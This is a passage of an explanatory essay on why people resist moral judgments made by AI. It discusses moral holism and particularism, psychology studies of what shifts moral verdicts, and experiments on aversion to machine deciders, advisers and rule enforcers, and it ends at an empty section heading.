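# Why people resist moral judgments made by AI, and whether AI can take circumstances into account

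## What a moral judgment takes into account, and what it means for AI to make one

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already take part in moral judgment. Some remove posts that break a website's rules, some help courts estimate a defendant's risk of rearrest, and chatbots answer people who ask what they should do. Many people object to this. Given the choice, they tend to prefer a human's moral verdict (a judgment that a particular act, person or choice is right, wrong, permissible or blameworthy), and often prefer their own most of all. A common complaint is that a machine cannot take the particulars of a case into account. Assessing that complaint requires knowing which particulars matter to a moral verdict, and what kind of machine, doing what job, people have in mind when they complain.

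### One shooting, several verdicts

A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) described this case about as briefly in an online survey, to collect human answers that a program could learn from. It was one of 300 vignettes, which are short written cases for people to judge. About 59% of respondents supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. These percentages come from very few people. The survey had 101 participants, in six groups with different vignettes, and the figures are consistent with ten, four and three people out of seventeen. The majority for the farmer is a little surprising because the vignette contains no threat, so his supporters must have either imagined one or supported him without one.

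Adding details to the sentence can change how we judge the shot. If the stranger has raised a rifle, the shot becomes much easier to defend. If he is shouting for help because his car has gone into a ditch, it becomes very hard to defend. If he is a neighbour whom the farmer recognised, we want to know why the farmer fired. Other details make no difference, such as that the barn is red, the month is October or the farm grows barley. These are predictions from ordinary moral sense, not survey results, but one experiment comes close to the neighbour version. Nobes (2023) retells a vignette by the psychologists Mark Alicke and Teresa Davis in which a householder, knowing that his wife and daughter are away, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires. Participants rated the householder's blame at 3.61 out of 10 when the dead man turned out to be a burglar, and at 5.78 when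 he turned out to be an innocent family friend.

The householder saw and knew the same things both times, so a fact he could not have known moved the verdict by two points. People disagree about whether it should have, a problem philosophers call moral luck.

The *situational context* of a case is the set of particulars that can change its moral verdict, such as motive, relationship, consent and likely outcome. A *morally relevant feature* is a fact that counts for or against the verdict. *Moral sensitivity* is the ability to pick out such features from everything else in the case, while *context sensitivity* is how far a verdict changes when a circumstance changes. A judge who convicts or acquits a farmer based on the color of the farmer's barn has high context sensitivity but almost no moral sensitivity.

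### Holism, and whether principles survive it

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that, in general, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another and be irrelevant in a third. This doctrine is called the holism of reasons. For example, the fact that the stranger is coming straight toward the farmer counts in favour of shooting if the stranger has a rifle raised, but in favour of going out to meet him if he is calling for an ambulance.

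The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from outside ethics. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you believe you have taken a drug that makes red things look blue and blue things look red, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue. It no longer counts as evidence for red at all, rather than being outweighed by stronger evidence. Dancy thinks moral reasons work the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in its favour when someone is protesting against a law that meddles in private life.

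Holists have names for background facts that affect whether, or how strongly, another fact counts as a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. The humour is a reason to make the remark if the audience will enjoy it, and the audience is then an "enabler". If the remark is also offensive, that may be a "defeater", so that the humour is no longer a reason at all. An overly sombre mood in the room can intensify the reason. None of these background facts is itself the reason for making the joke.

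Dancy also defends particularism, a stronger view that people easily confuse with holism. Particularism is the view that moral thought does not depend on a supply of principles and that a good enough judge could do without them. Generalists think that moral thought does need principles, and their obvious reply to the awkward examples is to write the exceptions into the principles. Väyrynen, in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, points out that most of us already do this when we say that it is wrong to hurt people but allow for self-defence. "Keep your promises" becomes "keep your promises unless what you promised was immoral", and then "or unless someone forced the promise out of you", and so on until nobody can think of another counterexample.

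Dancy doubts that the list of conditions has any natural end, though he grants that people may eventually run out of new counterexamples. His more interesting objection is that even a finished list is not a reason. If I promised to do something, my promise is the reason I should do it, and the fact that nobody forced me to promise is only a condition for its being a reason. On this view, the generalist's long list guarantees that it contains a reason, but Dancy sees no need for such a guarantee.

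That may be correct about what a reason is, but the generalist's practical point still holds. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that whether something counts as a reason could vary in a regular way, which a principle can capture. On their reading of Kant, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour when the happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. The relevance of happiness varies, but a principle governs how. Dancy has answered that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents", and generalists reply that this depends on what goodness turns out to be, which holism does not settle. McKeever and Ridge also argue that somebody who reliably gets new cases right must be responding to a pattern with a finite number of reasons, enablers and defeaters in it.

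Holism is a problem for an AI system that gives every fact a fixed weight and adds up the weights, but not for one that has rules about combinations of facts, provided that someone can find those rules. Particularism would be a bigger problem for anyone writing rules, though a system that learned from cases without any explicit rules might avoid that problem too.

### What moves people's verdicts

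Psychologists study which facts change people's moral judgments, rather than which facts should. The standard experiment independently varies whether a person meant harm and whether harm occurred. In *Moral Judgments*, a review of the field, Malle (2021) reports that people consistently judge an accident more harshly than a harmless act, a failed attempt to do harm more harshly than an accident, and a successful attempt most harshly. Motives matter as well as intentions. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. When harm is accidental, people ask whether the person could have prevented it and whether it was their job to. If the farmer mistook his neighbour for a burglar, they will want to know whether he could have called out first.

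Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mental states* that people look into a wrongdoer's intentions when the likely benefit is worth the mental effort and social risk, and otherwise ignore them. People also give more weight to signs that the harm was unintended when the wrongdoer is a relative than when the wrongdoer is a stranger.

The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Malle and co-workers used the dilemma in which a runaway train will kill several people unless someone switches it onto a track where it will kill one. Of the participants asked whether switching was permissible, 65% said yes. If "wrong" simply meant "not permissible", about 35% of another group should have called the switch wrong after the event, but 49% did. Judgments of blame also depend more on the outcome than judgments of wrongness do. Other experiments found hardly any difference between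 such terms, so the size of the gap probably depends on the set-up. Even so, it would be rash to compare people's answers about blame with a machine's answers about permissibility and call the difference a moral disagreement.

Moral judgments also take into account the relationship between the people involved. A mother who doesn't feed her hungry child does something terrible, but a restaurant owner who doesn't feed a hungry passer-by usually doesn't. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans how much they expect each of 20 relationships to serve care, even exchange, authority, or sex and partnership. Housemates, for instance, scored very high on exchange and fairly low on care. These expectations predicted how wrong another 1,320 Americans would find particular acts within particular relationships, and did so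 better than models based on kinship, closeness or mutual dependence. People judged an act more harshly when it undermined several of these functions at once. The original article stated this last finding backwards, and *Author Correction* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2024) fixed the error.

In an older experiment in Malle's review, participants judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their own mother, a classmate or a foreigner. The thief's identity affected how *bad* they found the theft, but not how *wrong* they found it. This seems to conflict with the findings of Earp and colleagues, probably because the two studies varied different relationships. The older experiment varied the thief's closeness to the person judging, which may only change how that person feels about the thief. Earp and colleagues varied the tie between the person acting and the person affected, which changes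 what the two owe each other.

When the person judging is also the victim, both ties matter. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Chinese participants to imagine several offences, such as doing 80% of a job and receiving half the pay. They minded least when a parent had short-changed them and most when a salesperson had. In a later comparison with a wider set of offences, Chinese participants were stricter than Americans toward bosses, colleagues and salespeople, and Americans were stricter toward parents. The differences between relationships can be small (in one study, 5.37 for parents and 5.61 for bosses on a seven-point scale), but they recur. The cross-cultural result means there may be no single human pattern for a machine to match.

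Emotion is the most disputed influence. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that quick, feeling-driven intuitions produce most moral verdicts and that reasoning mostly justifies them afterwards. Joshua Greene gives feeling a more limited role. He argues that it favours verdicts that follow a rule, such as not killing, while slower thought favours whatever has the best total outcome. Malle leaves the controversy out of his review but mentions that people judge an act bad faster than they report any feeling about it, which is hard to square with a simple version of the view that feelings come first. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) reports a small survey in which vivid suffering, closer relationships and stated benefits affected people's judgments. It is less clear whether vivid suffering should affect them. A description of someone's screams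 may add no harm that was not already in the case, but it may also make readers notice harm they had overlooked.

### Influences that nobody would defend

It is harder to excuse people for being influenced by the order in which they read a set of cases. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that order changed judgments about runaway-train dilemmas, among professional philosophers as well as other people. They found the effect again in 2015 after asking philosophers to reflect carefully.

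Some of the more colourful effects have held up less well. Simone Schnall and colleagues reported in 2008 that thoughts of cleanliness, or washing one's hands, made moral verdicts milder. A direct replication in 2014, with larger samples, did not find this effect. Experimenters had also claimed that disgust, from a foul smell for example, makes verdicts harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled those experiments in 2015 and found a small average effect, which disappeared once they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

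Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, cite two other classic experiments as evidence that human moral judgments are unstable, one using the smell of cinnamon rolls and the other the noise of a lawnmower. But those experiments measured whether people helped someone, not what they thought was right, and critics have questioned the validity of experiments in this tradition. Order effects are better evidence that human moral judgments are unstable.

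In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) regard the way human priorities shift between situations as a necessary or valuable part of moral thinking, and they think particularism fits it better than any fixed framework. That seems right when judgments shift with relationships and intentions, but it is much less convincing when they shift with the order in which cases are presented. Someone whose verdict on the farmer depends on which vignette came before is not responding to anything about the farmer. Variation in people's verdicts therefore does not by itself show that the reasons vary, and a machine that copied all of it would also copy order effects like this one.

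### Four jobs

Studies of "moral AI" often run together jobs that raise quite different worries.

A system *decides* when its output takes effect without a person intervening, as when a self-driving car distributes risk between its passenger and a pedestrian. It *advises* when it gives a recommendation to a person, who then chooses what to do. An AI system that advises people on what would be morally right is usually called an artificial moral adviser. In the best-known proposal, by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, users enter their own moral standards and the program works out what follows from them, within a few limits set by experts. Liu and colleagues note that the user can accept the advice, ignore it or ask someone else. An objection to machines making the final decision does not apply to such an adviser, although an objection to people handing over their moral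 thinking might.

*Scoring a person's character* is different again, because it judges a person rather than an act. The two kinds of judgment can conflict. In one experiment that Malle describes, people thought it more immoral to steal a dead chicken than to have sex with one, but took having sex with it as the stronger sign of a bad or abnormal character. The nearest example in public use is probably COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years, though its predictions could easily be read as judgments of character. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, recount the news organisation ProPublica's finding that the program made as many mistakes about white defendants as about black ones, but that the mistakes tended to favour the white defendants and harm the black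 ones.

Finally, a system may *enforce a rule* that somebody else has written, as a program that takes down abusive posts does. Moral discretion, the freedom to depart from a rule when the case seems to call for it, matters most here. A person can want very little discretion in an enforcer, so that everyone gets the same treatment, and a great deal in an adviser. Survey respondents who are asked whether they would accept "AI making moral decisions" therefore have to guess which role is meant.

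### Three kinds of machine

The systems differ as much as the jobs do. The oldest kind applies *fixed rules* written by a programmer, and the particularists' objection applies to it. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the rule "avoid all violence" conflicts with protecting people, because someone could tackle an armed attacker before he hurts anyone. Giubilini and Savulescu concede that such conflicts occur but expect them to be rare. Liu and colleagues answer that moral values conflict every day, and that a programmer would have to foresee the combinations.

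A *preference model* gets its numbers from people instead. Researchers show participants pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney, record which one they choose, and fit a statistical model to predict later choices. In a simple version, each feature of a patient has a weight, the weights add up to a score, and the gap between the two scores determines the probability that people will choose one patient over the other. With the usual logistic formula, equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means about 73% and a lead of two about 88%. Holism is an objection to this simple version because the weights are fixed, so "carries a gun" counts the same for a burglar as for a police officer. A modeller can add a weight for "carries a gun and wears a police uniform", but must think of that combination and have enough choices to estimate it.

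A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind current chatbots, learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. It takes the farmer's case as a paragraph of prose, so nobody has to decide in advance which features to record. This removes the most obvious barrier to noticing an unusual circumstance, but it also means that anything in the paragraph might affect the answer, including irrelevant details such as the colour of the barn. In practice, the kinds of system are combined. Developers commonly use a preference model to train an LLM toward answers that people rate highly, and may put fixed rules around the finished product. Even so, applying evidence about one kind to another requires an argument, because a criticism that was fair of a rule-based program in 2015 may be unfair of a chatbot now, or fair for a different reason.

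### Where "algorithm aversion" comes from

People resisted machine judgment before it was applied to these moral questions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about their patients and clients with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas generally did as well or better, but clinicians were largely unpersuaded. The term *algorithm aversion* dates from 2015, when Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey ran experiments on forecasting. Participants who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The term now covers any preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm's is at least as good.

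People do seem to hold machines to a higher standard. In a German survey that Bonnefon and colleagues describe, respondents guessed that human experts are wrong 20 to 30% of the time when they predict loan defaults or reoffending, which is probably an underestimate, but wanted a machine to be wrong less than 10% of the time. Errors in loan predictions can eventually be counted, but there is no such check on a verdict about the farmer. Ten of about seventeen people supported him, so a machine that blamed him would disagree with most of them, but it wouldn't necessarily be mistaken. To call a preference for human moral verdicts algorithm aversion in the strict sense, one has to show that the machine's verdicts are at least as good, which requires some account of what makes a moral verdict good.

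## What people think a machine misses when it judges

Psychologists can partly avoid this difficulty by telling participants how a decision turned out. If a doctor and a computer each decide to operate on an injured child, and the child recovers both times, the computer's decision did not have a worse result. Many people still object to the computer. Researchers have studied three beliefs about machines that might explain why: that they cannot think or feel, that they only add up consequences, and that they apply rules without regard to the case. Researchers can fairly easily show that people hold such a belief, but have much more difficulty showing that it causes the objection.

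### That machines cannot think or feel

People seem to credit one another with two broad kinds of mental capacity, which psychologists call agency (the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions) and experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain, fear and happiness). Most people grant a computer some agency, since it can play chess, but almost no experience. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray suggested that this is partly why people do not want machines to make moral decisions. They tested the idea in nine studies with Americans and Canadians recruited online.

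In one study, 242 people read about a new model of car. Half read that a human driver would make any life-and-death decisions, and half that a computer program would. They then rated how permissible this was on a five-point scale. Ratings averaged 4.33 for the human and 2.80 for the program, a gap of 1.6 standard deviations (Cohen's d, for which psychologists usually call 0.8 large). The gap was about the same for parole decisions, where a committee of experts and community representatives scored 3.42 and a supercomputer called CompNet scored 1.80. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far each decider had 12 mental capacities. For agency, CompNet scored 2.73 and the committee 3.88. For experience, CompNet scored 1.20 and the committee 3.70.

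These participants may have assumed that a machine would decide badly, so Bigman and Gray told other groups what the decision was and how it ended. In their scenario, a car has hit a boy called Jason and damaged his spinal cord. Surgery could save him from paralysis but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. In one study, the decider goes ahead and Jason dies. Participants gave a doctor who made this decision 2.81 for permissibility and a computer 1.91 (d = 0.79). In a later study, Jason recovered, and the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71 (d = 0.62). The computer was therefore rated slightly lower when Jason recovered than the doctor was when he died, though these ratings came from separate groups who read slightly different descriptions. The results were similar in a study of drone strikes with 459 participants. Ratings were higher overall when the strike killed a terrorist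 than when it killed four children on their way to school, but the gap of 1.6 points between a human officer and a computer did not narrow significantly.

Participants were rating whether the computer should be making this kind of decision, and one good outcome doesn't settle that. Someone can accept that the computer got Jason's case right and still expect it to get the next one wrong.

To test whether perceived mind explains the aversion, Bigman and Gray used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect seems to pass through an intermediate variable. The method takes how much lower people rate the machine's mind than the human's. It multiplies that gap by the estimated rise in permissibility for each extra point of perceived mind, among people who read about the same decider. In the parole study, people rated CompNet 1.15 points lower than the committee on agency, and each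 extra point of agency went with about 0.7 more points of permissibility. Agency therefore accounts for about 0.8 of the 1.6-point gap in permissibility. Experience accounts for about 0.2 by the same method, which leaves 0.6 unexplained.

Studies differ on whether people resist a machine's moral decisions more because it seems less able to think (agency) or less able to feel (experience). Agency explained most of the resistance in the parole study, and only agency had a statistically significant effect in the study of a successful surgery. In a failed drone strike, experience explained four times as much as agency. But participants in that study had read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion", and when Bigman and Gray repeated it without those words, the two explained nearly equal amounts. It is hard to say from these results which matters more to people.

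A more basic problem is that the two numbers in the multiplication rest on different kinds of evidence. The first comes from an experiment, because Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a human or a machine. The second, which links people's beliefs about the machine to their objections, is only a correlation. People who hate the idea of a computer granting parole may rate it lower on everything, including intelligence, or a general distrust of technology may lower both ratings. The multiplication would give the same result in either case. This kind of mediation analysis can show that the data are consistent with a causal link, but testing for one requires changing the belief and seeing whether the objection changes too.

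Bigman and Gray tested whether people would find it more permissible for a computer to decide about Jason if it seemed to have emotions. They had 240 people listen to a recording of the computer. Some heard a flat voice that said it had no emotions, and others heard an expressive voice that claimed to have them. The expressive voice raised perceived experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .32). Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine with feelings is also unnerving, and that this cancelled out the benefit of seeming to have them. This is possible, although they proposed it after seeing the result. The recording was also a weak test, because it closed less than a third of the gap in perceived experience between the computer and the doctor, whom participants in an earlier study had scored at about 4.

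A study that involved no machine provides better evidence for their theory. Participants read about a Colonel Jones who orders a risky drone strike. He was described as having a high or low capacity for thought, and a high or low capacity for feeling. The permissibility rating was 3.27 when he was a good thinker and 2.71 when he was a poor one. For high and low feeling, it was 3.24 and 2.76. Perceived mind therefore affects whom people will accept as a moral decision-maker, at least among humans. This effect, about half a point, is much smaller than the gap between Jones and the computer, but even a colonel with little capacity for feeling has far more of a mind than CompNet.

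Machines also became more acceptable in two ways that did not involve giving them a mind. One was to have the machine advise. When 100 people chose who should decide about Jason, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with a recommendation from the computer. The other was to give the machine a higher success rate than the doctor. When both had a success rate of 75%, 7% of participants chose the computer, which is algorithm aversion in the strict sense. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. The higher rate helped only when people could compare the two directly. Participants who rated a single decider did not rate it significantly higher at 95% than at 75%, even though they had read that the average doctor's rate was 75%.

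Most people will let a machine make a life-and-death decision, even if they think it has almost no feelings, as long as it is plainly better at getting the result they want. A machine can meet that condition more easily in surgery, where everyone wants the patient to live, than in the trial of a farmer who shot a stranger, where people disagree about what a good verdict would be.

### That machines only add up consequences

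Bigman and Gray tested only decisions with moral stakes, so their participants may have been averse to machines making important decisions of any kind. In 2022, Dietvorst and Bartels compared decisions with and without moral stakes in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. They suspected that people object to how algorithms decide, which is by *maximising*, or choosing whatever scores best on a measure fixed in advance. A route planner, for example, minimises expected travel time and ignores everything else about the journey.

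People do expect this of algorithms. Dietvorst and Bartels asked 707 Americans about seven decisions a health insurer makes, from which customers to send advertisements to whether to pay for a prescribed medicine. Participants rated how likely a human employee and an algorithm were to decide in ways such as "considering data alone". The algorithm scored 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was about the same for all seven decisions.

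People object more to an algorithm making a decision when they see the decision as a moral one. Another 706 people imagined that their insurer was about to replace an employee with an algorithm, and rated how likely they would be to switch to another company on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 1.81 if the algorithm would choose who received advertisements, which few saw as a moral matter, and 3.38 if it would decide about prescriptions, which many did. Across the seven decisions, people wanted to switch more when they found a decision more morally relevant (r = .93) and when they found maximising less acceptable (r = −.96). Correlations between seven averages can easily make a relationship look stronger than it is. For individual participants the figures were .42 and .41, which is still substantial.

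Two further studies, of about 200 and 400 people, tested whether people simply prefer humans for any important decision. Participants considered six allocation decisions, such as which group gets a shop's coupons and which group a helicopter rescues from a flood, and read that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. The more they saw a decision as a moral one, the more they favored the human. In the larger study, this remained true after Dietvorst and Bartels adjusted for how important people thought each decision was.

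All of this evidence is correlational, like the link between perceived mind and permissibility. But Dietvorst and Bartels also ran an experiment, with 1,605 participants, that changed what people believed about how a decision-maker would decide. Participants read about an insurer that appointed either an employee or an algorithm as its new decision-maker for prescriptions. Some also read that the company would train the new decision-maker to maximise "specific concrete measures of outcomes", weighing only measurable costs and benefits. If people object to algorithms because they think algorithms maximise, they should also object to an employee who does so, and the training should have less effect on their view of the algorithm, since they already expect it to maximise.

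| Decision-maker | No mention of maximising | Trained to maximise |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | 2.10 | 2.66 |
| Algorithm | 2.91 | 3.08 |

*Average intention to switch insurer, from 1 (would not switch) to 5 (would switch), in the experiment by Dietvorst and Bartels.*

The training raised people's likelihood of leaving a company by 0.56 points if it used an employee, but by only 0.17 points if it used an algorithm. This cut the gap between the two from 0.81 points to 0.42, so maximising seems to explain about half of the objection. Dietvorst and Bartels suggest that people expect an employee to keep considering other things, such as moral rules, despite the training. If so, the true share is higher than half.

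It is less clear what participants disliked about maximising. An insurer that decides which medicines to cover by "measurable costs and benefits" sounds like one that puts money before its patients. People could dislike that and still be happy for a machine to maximise the number of lives saved. *Consequentialism* is the view that only outcomes matter morally. Its best-known form, *utilitarianism*, counts everyone's well-being equally. A *utilitarian judgment* picks the act with the best total outcome, even if it harms someone. To test whether people distrust machines for being utilitarian, a study needs a machine with a more respectable goal than an insurer's.

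Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, used an adviser with no commercial interest. They ran four preregistered studies in Britain, publishing their plans before collecting data, with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a baby's crying will give them away unless someone smothers the baby. In another, someone can divert poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients into a room with one. Either a human expert or an AI then gave advice, using the same words. Utilitarian advisers supported the killing by appealing to the greater good, and the others opposed it, saying that killing people is just wrong.

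Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame a person more for following its advice. The difference in trust was clear but modest (standardised coefficients of 0.12 in this study and 0.29 in the next), and participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the middle of the scale. They also trusted advisers less for recommending that someone smother the baby, but not for recommending that someone divert the gas, where most participants agreed with the advice. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for agreement with the advice, participants trusted the utilitarian advisers less in both kinds of case.

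The next study, with 1,030 participants, added dilemmas in which nobody gets killed. In one, an engineer must choose between spending a week building houses for charity, as she had planned, and staying with her mother, who is lonely and housebound after an operation. Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian side in these dilemmas, and participants had less trust in advisers who took that side. This distrust was just disagreement, as it disappeared after adjusting for participants' own views. But advisers who recommended killing for the greater good were trusted less even after that adjustment.

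Participants in this study also reported how surprised they were by the advice. They were more surprised when an AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when a human gave utilitarian advice. They do seem to expect AI to be utilitarian, but that does not seem to be why they trust it less, because the AI's disadvantage did not depend on whether it recommended the killing. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, a summary of the project, says that people trust AI advisers less "particularly when AI systems base their advice on utilitarian principles". But the main tests found no significant difference between how much utilitarian advice lowered trust in an AI and how much it lowered trust in a human. In one analysis, which adjusted for agreement in the killing dilemmas, it lowered trust in the human more.

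What people expect of an AI's future advice may matter more. Participants who agreed with a human adviser tended to think they would agree again on a different problem. Those who agreed with the AI were less confident of this, as if its good advice had been a fluke. The effect was small in both studies (coefficients of 0.10 and 0.19), but it could help explain why people give an AI, perhaps including the computer that cured Jason, so little credit for a single good answer.

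People who see an AI's right answer as a fluke may think the AI is erratic, or that it is following a principle that happened to give the right answer this time. Myers and Everett tried to distinguish these views in their last two studies by showing people several unnamed advisers and asking which was the AI. In the larger study, with 377 participants, a man with a bomb tells an employee to kill one colleague to save the other five. One variation changes a detail that should not matter (the employee is a woman), and another changes a detail that might (there are about 1,000 people to save). One adviser always said to kill, one always said not to, one changed its answer only when there were 1,000 people to save, and one only when the employee was a woman.

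Nearly half of the participants (48.5%) picked the adviser who always said to kill as the most likely to be an AI. The most common choice for the human, at 38%, was the adviser who always refused. This suggests that people expect AI to be rigidly utilitarian more than they expect it to be erratic, although in the smaller study, which had no consistently utilitarian adviser, they picked the erratic one as the AI. Participants most trusted the adviser who always refused, although Myers and Everett had predicted that they would most trust the one who responded to the morally relevant change. They trusted that responsive adviser about as much as the one who always said to kill, and they trusted only the adviser who changed its mind because the employee was a woman less.

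These participants preferred an adviser that ignored a particular circumstance to one that considered it, which counts against the view that people resist machines because machines ignore circumstances. But people may want a firm rule against killing a colleague and something more flexible for the farmer or for an employee who arrives late.

### That machines apply the rule whatever the case

An experiment on income that used real money gave a different result. In a study published in 2022, Johanna Jauernig, Matthias Uhl and Gari Walkowitz examined whether people prefer human decision-makers because they are human or because they can depart from a rule. They invited students to a laboratory in early 2020 and made some "workers" and the rest "deciders".

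The workers spent eight minutes in pairs, dragging sliders on a screen to the exact middle and earning ten cents for each one. The computer then doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen worker in each pair and put both workers' earnings into a common pot. Several ways of dividing the pot sound fair, such as splitting it equally, letting each worker take what they earned, or sharing only the lucky bonus. Before the work started, each decider had chosen one of six rules for dividing it, and a lottery among their choices had selected one, but the workers did not know which.

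In the first study, 60 workers could choose whether an algorithm or a human would apply the rule. The algorithm would apply it automatically. The human would see what each worker had earned and who had been lucky, and could then keep the rule or switch to another at no cost. Choosing either option cost a worker ten cents, and workers with no preference could keep the money. Of the workers, 55% paid for the human, 18% for the algorithm and 27% for neither. People had chosen the rule in either case and the algorithm only applied it, so the workers had no reason to fear a hidden bias in the program.

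The workers may have preferred a human decider because they liked having a person involved, perhaps so that there would be somebody to blame, or because they liked the human's moral discretion. In the second study, with 58 workers, a human decider could still change the rule but would lose the entire fee of ten euros by doing so. If workers just wanted a human, they should still have paid for one. Only 14% did, while 19% paid for the algorithm and 67% kept their money. The preference for a human disappeared when there was no realistic chance that the human would use discretion.

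The design is elegant, and the participants were choosing with their own money, though not much of it. But it doesn't include an algorithm with discretion, a case that matters more now than it did in 2020. Without that case, we can't tell whether the workers wanted discretion from any source or only from a human. The samples were also small, and the students came from a technical university, so they may have been unusually comfortable with algorithms. Because the two studies took place at different times, participants were not randomly assigned between them.

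Workers who ended up with a human decider who could change the rule for free had positioned about 19 sliders on average, against 28 for those who ended up with the algorithm. The experimenters think that the poor performers were hoping for mercy. Most would have been disappointed, because only 4 of the 20 such deciders changed the rule, and all four went back to the one they had proposed at the start. They were overruling the lottery, and there is little sign that they were responding to the particular pair of workers they were judging.

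Discretion has a drawback when the person who has it also has something to gain. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) studied moral compliance, which means upholding moral rules that somebody else has set, such as checking suppliers for a company that has committed itself to buying nothing made with forced labour. In one scenario, a maker of athletic shoes gives this job to either an executive or an AI system, after the same ethical training, and participants learn that there is money to be made by being lax. The 259 participants were slightly keener to buy the shoes if the AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.26). The AI also did better in a study of milk and T-shirts with 396 Australian students (d = 0.42 and 0.32), and much better in a study of a bank, where 299 people rated the company and its choice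 of checker (d = 0.73).

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that this is because people suspect humans of ulterior motives. At the bank, participants rated such motives at 4.36 out of 7 for the human and 3.02 for the AI, and a mediation analysis was consistent with this explanation. The researchers then tried to change the suspicion directly by telling some of another 601 participants that the checker, human or AI, had previously put financial gain before ethics. If ulterior motives fully explained the AI's lead, this should have narrowed it. Instead, interest in buying fell by about 1.35 points for both, and the AI's lead stayed at about 0.3. However, participants still thought the AI had fewer ulterior motives than the human, so the experiment had not fully equalized suspicion of the two.

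In the last study in the series, which compared the roles directly, 302 Americans rated whether an AI or a human would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The average was 34.5 when the job was to decide the company's labour standards and 46.9 when it was to uphold existing ones. People were more willing to have a machine enforce moral rules than write them, but 46.9 is about even, so this study does not show that they prefer the machine for enforcement. In the earlier scenarios, the human was an executive whose company rewarded profit, which may be why the AI came out ahead.

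When people gave reasons in their own words, 52% of the group that considered writing the standards mentioned something like the complexity, emotion or subjectivity of moral situations. In the group that considered enforcing them, 33% did, and 35% mentioned that an AI has no selfish motives. Many people, then, believe that a machine will stick to the rule, and think this is bad in a judge but good in an inspector.

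### Which belief matters most

None of these experiments tests the three beliefs against one another, and points on a permissibility scale can't be converted into ten-cent payments in a laboratory. If mediation analysis were enough to rank them, the belief that machines have no mind would easily come first. In both the failed surgery and the failed drone strike, the difference between the human and the machine was no longer significant once Bigman and Gray accounted for perceived mind.

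Experiments that directly changed one factor suggest that people object more to how they expect machines to decide than to what machines are. Giving a computer an emotional voice did little to improve people's view of it. Telling people that an employee would maximise removed about half of the employee's advantage over an algorithm, and making discretion expensive removed all of the human's advantage in the laboratory. Such experiments are the right kind of evidence for this question, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one insurance scenario and 118 student workers.

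These beliefs may also depend on one another. Someone who believes CompNet cannot really think will naturally expect it to apply a formula, so a machine's supposed lack of a mind could be the reason people expect it to maximise or to follow rules. If that is right, people might accept a machine that visibly did neither, even if they still thought it had no feelings.

Maximising is also closely related to rule-following. Dietvorst and Bartels point out that a maximiser brings the same objective to every trade-off, whereas people often choose their objective after seeing the details. But a maximiser is still very sensitive to some circumstances. A utilitarian machine judging the farmer would need to know whether the stranger had a rifle, how likely he was to use it and how many people were in the house, and its verdict could change with each answer. It would give no weight to the stranger being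 the farmer's neighbour, or to a promise the farmer had made him, unless these affected the outcome. So when people complain that machines ignore context, they often mean that machines consider the wrong parts of it. People who believe their own morals are unusual have a further reason to make that complaint, because they may doubt that any general objective would suit them.

The results on discretion and on consistency are harder to reconcile. Workers paid for a decider who could depart from the rule, but Myers and Everett's participants had the most trust in an adviser who never departed from "do not kill". The workers did not know what the rule was, and discretion is more attractive when the rule might be one you hate. They also had money at stake in their own case, while Myers and Everett's participants were judging a stranger's dilemma. People probably want exceptions to rules about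 sharing money but not to rules about killing, in which case the demand for discretion would depend on context.

### From CompNet to chatbots

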